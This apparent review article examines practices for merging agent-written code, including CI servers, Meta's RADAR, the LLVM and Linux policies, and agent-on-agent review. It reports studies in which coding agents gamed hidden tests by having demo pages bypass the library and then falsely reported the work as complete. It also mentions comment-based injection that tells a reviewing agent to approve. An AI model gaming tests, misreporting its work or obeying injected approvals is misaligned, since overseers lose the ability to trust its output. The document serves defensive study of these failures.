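Sumner could check an agent's claims against evidence the agent had not produced. If an agent reported that a command worked, he could check that against tests from before the port and an old program that already ran the command. He also knew the code well enough to judge a sample of the reviewers' findings.

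As far as the study reports, the operator had no old program to compare with. She could probably judge what she saw well, because she knew how the practice scheduled its appointments and could try a new page. But trying a page as its intended user would miss a flaw like the one that showed Alice's record to Ben.

For the parts she could not see, she had reports from other software, which agents had presumably written. She could still check some of these parts independently. She could restore a backup to a spare machine and look for last week's appointments. If that takes an hour and rebuilding lost records would take 500 hours, the test is worthwhile if the chance of needing a backup that turns out to be unusable is above 1 in 500. For payroll, she could compare a month's results with those from the practice's earlier method. The study mentions neither check.

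Most new software resembles the healthcare platform more than Bun. A team adding a feature has no earlier version of that feature to test it against, so the Bun port is weak evidence that agents can safely write a million lines of something new.

Both accounts come from people close to the work. Sumner led the port, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the operator's part in creating the platform may have made the interpretation too favourable. They do not say whether she is a co-author. Bun's code is public, so critics like Kelley and Lockwood can check parts of Sumner's account, but outsiders cannot examine the healthcare platform.

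Each is also a single project, and people are less likely to write up a project that failed this way. If ten teams tried to ship code they had not read and only the two that succeeded published an account, readers would see two successes and no failures. Development can also stall after a project is published. Lockwood noted in July that two other showcases of agent-written software, Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's FastRender browser, had received no changes for months.

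## How teams decide what agent-written code to merge

Jarred Sumner and the healthcare platform's operator each worked out their own reasons for accepting code they had not fully read. Software teams face that decision with every pull request, so most adopt standard practices for making it. These practices prevent different failures, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Test results the agent cannot change

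A continuous-integration server is a separate system that downloads each pull request, runs the project's tests on that code and posts the results beside it. A developer who reads those results instead of the agent's report avoids several of the errors described earlier. A result from an older version cannot be mistaken for the current one, and the server shows the whole output, unlike the agent that kept only the lines containing "Checked". The evidence for this practice is indirect and consists mainly of false reports that a server would have exposed.

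An agent can edit the tests, because they usually sit in the same codebase as the code they check. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta merges some AI-generated changes without human review but excludes automated jobs with "test" in their names so that agents do not alter the testing system unsupervised.

### What agents deliver when they can run the tests

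An agent's results can be accurate and still hide that it built the wrong thing. Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) demonstrated this in *Building to the Test*. They gave agents a working data table, a grid on a web page that users can sort, select from and resize. The table was built with the React web framework, and they asked for the same table in Angular, another framework. They wanted a library that other programmers could build into their own pages.

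A set of 222 automated browser tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. The agents never saw the test code. Browser tests need a page to interact with, so these ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library.

The researchers ran the agents under three conditions. Some agents had no access to the tests. Others could run the tests and see which ones failed, but were told to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". The rest could run the tests without that warning. GitHub's Copilot agent did the task three times under each condition with each of two models, for 18 runs in total.

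Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo page took four functions (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) from the library or handled them itself.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Functions that bypassed the library, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Could run them, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
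| Could run them, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Could run them, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Could run them, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without access, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They wrote small tests of their own, but no agent tried the table in a browser. One considered it but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic".

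In the 11 runs where agents ran the tests, they passed all of them or all but one. But in seven of those runs, the demo page did at least one job itself, while the library's version was unused or did not exist. The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and its library was simply incomplete.

To confirm that the code was unused, the researchers replaced it with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a Claude library that the page depended on made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

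The agents did not disclose the problem in their reports. One GPT-5.5 agent listed sorting, selection and resizing as done and reported "222 passed" (Ma and colleagues counted 221). Its code was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library. A continuous-integration server would have broadly confirmed the test result.

The study covered only one task and two products, with three runs per combination, and the researchers leave open how common the behaviour is. The task also invited this behaviour, because the tests could reach the library only through a page that the agent wrote. Holding back some tests is not enough on its own, because more tests of the same kind would run on the same demo page and pass, and agents with no tests left out more. Somebody has to use the product as its users will, in this case by building a small new page with the library. Disabling new code to see whether the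 tests fail also works, and the healthcare operator did something similar when she recreated old failures.

### Tests written separately from the code

An agent that misunderstands a request is likely to repeat the misunderstanding in its tests. In the shop example, the agent wrote three tests, and none checked what happens when one customer asks for another's record. Tests from another source can catch such mistakes, as Bun's older test suite did during the port.

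The number of tests an agent writes for itself seems to have little effect on how many problems it solves. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on 500 real problems from Python projects. GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

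Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four models and compared each with its own earlier results.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before, of 500 | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 |

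None of the differences is statistically significant. Chen and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are useless, because the interval for Kimi runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 better, and agents without new test files could still run the project's existing tests. The effect may be small because the new test files held far more statements that print a value than statements that check one, and a printed value catches an error only if the agent reads it correctly. A long list of new tests in a pull request is therefore weak evidence that the code is right.

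Having a different program write the tests only partly solves the problem. *REAgent* (2026) evaluated a system that generates tests to help fix bugs, counting a test as correct if it exposed the original bug and passed once the known fix was in place. On average, 23% to 46% of the system's tests were correct, compared with 13% for a simpler method. The tests still helped agents fix more bugs.

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in tests written by a language model that had seen the agent's code. They found no test that passed on the agent's code but failed on the correct fix, and tests written without seeing the code did worse. The bigger problem was that some tests demanded too much and others too little. So who writes the test probably matters less than whether someone who knows the requirement has said what it should check.

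### Small changes and a named owner

LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read and review everything a language model wrote for them before asking anyone else to review it. The contributor counts as the author and must be able to answer questions about the work. LLVM advises newcomers to start with small changes they fully understand. The project wrote the rule after a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

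The rule exists because people who submit unread code save themselves time by leaving the checking to a reviewer. LLVM therefore asks that a contribution be worth more than the time it takes to review. It also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, with one exception so far, a bot that maintains build files.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* also requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, in which a contributor certifies their right to submit the code. An assistant that fixes a bug should reproduce it, confirm that the fix works, and state explicitly what it could not build or test, much as Yang and colleagues want agents' reports to do. The version issued with Linux 7.0 asks contributors to name the AI tool in an "Assisted-by" line. It's FOSS's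 *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who pushed for a written policy, promised a document without committing to enforce it.

These rules stop a team from accepting code that nobody can explain. Neither project gives figures on whether defects fell. The 1996 accountability experiment suggests that named owners check more, but in Wu and colleagues' survey, many of the developers who approved code they did not fully understand presumably had their names on it. The duty to answer questions looks like the stronger part of LLVM's rule, because a reviewer can test it by asking.

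Practitioners also link owning code to reading it. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) gathered 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label a sample of 3,100, and from that sample built a theory of how agents change review. Contributors said that code authors take more care when a team refuses "the AI did it" as an excuse, and that code nobody has read closely has no real owner. The sample consists of opinions, some from companies that sell review tools and some perhaps written by AI, and the researchers present their theory as claims for others to test.

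Small changes make a reviewer less likely to lose track or give up. Agarwal and colleagues cite research from before coding agents that linked the size and spread of a change to reviewers' workload and to the defects they found. Splitting the work does not help if the reviewer approves ten small pull requests as carelessly as one large one. It also creates a new risk that the feature fails even though its last stage passes, as in the FeatureArc runs, so somebody still has to test the finished feature.

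### Review depth set by risk

Teams sort changes by risk so that a change to the login system gets more attention than a corrected spelling. Practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues disagreed about whether review rules slow a team down, and the researchers suggest that it depends on the rule. Requiring human approval for every change adds delay, while requiring it only for important changes lets the rest merge quickly.

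Meta provides the most detailed account of this practice. In one year, the typical size of its changes roughly doubled and the number per developer rose 51%, mostly because of agents, while the share that got a review within a day fell. Its system, RADAR, decides which changes can skip the queue:

1. It excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and anything that needs an extra review.
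2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. By default, only the safest 5% of people's changes qualify. For AI jobs the limit is 20%, or 50% for jobs with a good record.
3. A language model reads the change. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and find no sign of a bug or security risk.
4. Automated checks run. Approved AI changes then wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

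Each type of AI job must also have gone 60 days without causing an incident, and a daily cap limits how many of its changes can merge.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often as others, and developers reverted them a third as often. RADAR picks the safest changes, so these lower rates don't show that skipping human review was safe. Adams and colleagues at Meta also say that the comparison is not causal.

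One of Meta's examples shows how much selection alone could lower the incident rate. At one setting, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes cause the remaining 40% of incidents, so their incident rate is (40/90) / (60/10), or about a thirteenth of the flagged group's, even if every change gets the same review. RADAR selects more strictly than this. Meta could measure the effect of human review by sending a random share of eligible changes to reviewers anyway.

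Median review time was 35% shorter for RADAR's changes, which is plausible. The paper also reports that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that other changes took several times as long.

### Gradual release and quick rollback

Some defects get past every check before the merge. Releasing a change to a few users first limits the damage, and being able to undo it quickly limits how long the damage lasts. In the earlier rule, these practices lower the loss L but not the chance of a defect. A defect that would cause a loss of 200 hours after a full release might cause a loss of about four if it shows up while only 2% of users have the change.

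That saving depends on the defect appearing early, and the one in Microsoft's July fix did not. The shop page that shows Alice's record to Ben would never raise an error. Undoing a code change does not bring back deleted data, so a change that alters stored records needs a backup that somebody has tried to restore.

### The case for agents reviewing agents

Most of these practices assume that a person reviews at least some of the code. Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that most changes should not need human review. His position paper presents no new data.

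Meta's figures support the premise that human review cannot keep up, since twice the lines per change and 1.5 times the changes come to about three times as much code per developer. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests with human review also fell. But the amount of code is partly a choice, and LLVM responded to the same pressure by making contributors do more of the checking. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for pull requests written by people. That figure depends on who counts as a reviewer, because in 40.1% of agents' pull requests the only person who looked was the developer who had started the agent.

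Monperrus also argues that human review of agents' code provides no real assurance. He says agents write plausible code whose errors are hard to see in a diff, so reviewers approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. Many practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues report the same thing, and it fits the research on automation bias. But reviewers at the company with the target spent longer on AI-labelled pull requests than on others. Measuring how many defects people catch in agents' code would settle the point, but Monperrus offers no such measurement. His main source for the weakness of human review is a 2015 Microsoft paper, which predates coding agents.

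His argument depends most on the premise that agents can do everything review is for, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge. He relies largely on benchmarks in which agents fix reported problems, and on studies that rate the quality of automated review comments. Fixing a reported problem is a different task from noticing what somebody else's fix left out. He also calls agents' reviews deterministic, although a study he co-wrote found that agents' scores on the same problems shifted by several points between passes.

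He concludes from these premises that an independent agent should review and sign off each change. People would step in when an agent flags uncertainty, and would remain responsible for approving high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. This proposal is closer to Meta's practice than the title suggests.

### The objections

If the same kind of model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same defects both times. Monperrus suggests requiring several different models to agree. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% (0.2³). If half of each reviewer's misses are defects that none of the three can detect, all three miss at least 10%. Requiring agreement also blocks more good changes. Three independent reviewers who each wrongly reject 10% of good changes would together block 27% (1 − 0.9³).

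An outsider can also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, such as a comment telling it to approve. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem. It matters most for public projects, which accept code from strangers.

Another objection is that nobody would understand the code any more. Monperrus replies that agents can explain it on demand, and he recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that review used to prompt. The practitioners worry that shallow review leaves people knowing less about the code, which makes their next review shallower. The experiment with students supports the first part of this, at least for code they had just built with an agent. On-demand explanations would help someone who knows what to ask, but they can also be wrong.

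Responsibility seems easier to fix. Monperrus concedes that an automated approval can leave nobody accountable for the harm a change causes, and he reserves human approval for cases where the law requires a named person. A team could go further and name an owner for every change, or for every automated job that produces changes, whether or not that person reads each line. The owner would be accountable for the decision to let the job run. This would settle who has to repair a defect, but it wouldn't help the team find one.

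### When a weaker model can catch a stronger agent's defects

To test the disputed premise directly, Guo and colleagues collected 154 runs in which GPT-5.4 tried to fix reported problems in ten Python projects. The projects' official tests, which the agent had not seen, showed that 101 of the fixes were defective, and 76 of these left out something necessary.

In one case, a filter in the web framework Django was supposed to reject any value except True and False. The agent added a check and a test for it:

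```
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    (reject the value)
```

Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the filter still accepted 1. The new line looks correct, and the agent's own test did not expose the fault.

The researchers asked six language models, all older or smaller than GPT-5.4, to accept or reject each result or say they were uncertain. The smallest model accepted all nine incomplete fixes in a development sample when it was shown only the changed code. The table covers 122 held-out runs, 90 of which were defective. Its last row covers 121 of the 122.

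| Reviewer and its evidence | Defective fixes rejected | Good fixes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), organised notes that nobody had checked | 70% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), official test results | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B), organised notes that nobody had checked | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen3 (235B), official test results | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, organised notes that nobody had checked | 69% | 62% |
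| GPT-4.1, official test results | 100% | 0% |
| Automatic checks, then Llama 3.1 (8B), no official tests | 76% | 66% |

When models reviewed fixes using unchecked notes, none separated good fixes from bad ones well, and a larger model was not reliably better. With official test results, even the smallest model was nearly perfect, but the same tests decided which fixes counted as defective, so the model only had to read the result correctly. Guo and colleagues present this performance as an upper limit and recommend letting a simple program act on a clear test result without asking a model.

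A team merging new code has no official tests that already check for the correct behavior. The last row shows the researchers' results without such tests. Their system rejected empty changes and changes that caused new errors. It then generated a test, kept it only if it failed on the old code, and ran it on the new code. Llama evaluated the remaining changes.

Based on the published rates, the system accepted about 19 fixes, of which about 15 were defective. It accepted roughly one in six of the defective fixes and one in eight of the good ones, so its approval didn't help a team identify good fixes. Generated tests were only slightly more useful, since 30% of the fixes that passed one were good, compared with about 26% of all fixes.

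These results count against Monperrus's current proposal, which requires agents' approvals to be reliable and agents to detect their own uncertainty. The system declined to decide 13 cases and got about 36 of the other 108 wrong. But its final reviewer was a small, old model, and a panel of current models might do far better. FaithDetector, which runs on a much stronger model, found most of the false claims in agents' reports, though that is a different task.

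The results also don't show that human review works, since no people took part, and a person who reads only the changed lines has the same difficulty seeing what is missing. Money is better spent on checks that can settle whether the code is correct, such as a comparison with an old program or a test from someone who knows the requirement. When such a check exists, it matters much less who reads the result.

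### An illustrative merge policy for three risk levels

The policy below is an invented example for a team that runs an online shop. Its thresholds are guesses that a real team would have to adjust.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Wording, formatting, documentation | Ordinary features and bug fixes, changes to existing tests | Logins, permissions, personal data, payments, stored records, release scripts |
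| Size limit | None | 400 changed lines | 200 changed lines |
| Tests | Existing tests pass on the server | Also tests of behaviour that a person listed before the agent started | Also tests of what the software must refuse, and proof that they fail without the new code |
| Agent review | Can approve; any doubt moves the change to medium | Advises the reviewer | Advises the reviewers |
| Human review | Somebody reads a random tenth after the merge | One person other than the developer who started the agent | Two people, and the owner explains the change without the agent's help |
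| Release | Everyone at once | 5% of users for a day | 1% of users for a week, with a backup that somebody has restored |

Every change has a named owner. A script that agents cannot edit sets the level of each change based on the files and data the change touches, not on the agent's description. If a change fits two levels, it gets the higher one.

Suppose a team merges 300 changes a month, of which 200 are low risk, 80 medium and 20 high. Reading a sample of 20 low-risk changes for 15 minutes each takes five hours. The medium-risk changes take 40 hours at half an hour each, and the high-risk ones take 60 hours if two people each spend an hour and a half on every change. The total is 105 hours, compared with 150 if one person spent half an hour on every change, and each high-risk change gets six times as much review time. The sample helps the team notice problems in the low-risk group. If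 5% of those changes had a defect, a month's sample would include at least one defective change 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). If only 1% did, the chance would be 18%, so the team would have to combine several months of samples.

The customer page from the security example is only a few lines long, but the script marks it as high risk because it shows personal data. Before the agent starts, the owner writes down who must not see a record. In one of the resulting tests, Ben requests Alice's record. The test fails on the agent's first version and passes once the agent adds the ownership check, which is the proof the policy requires.
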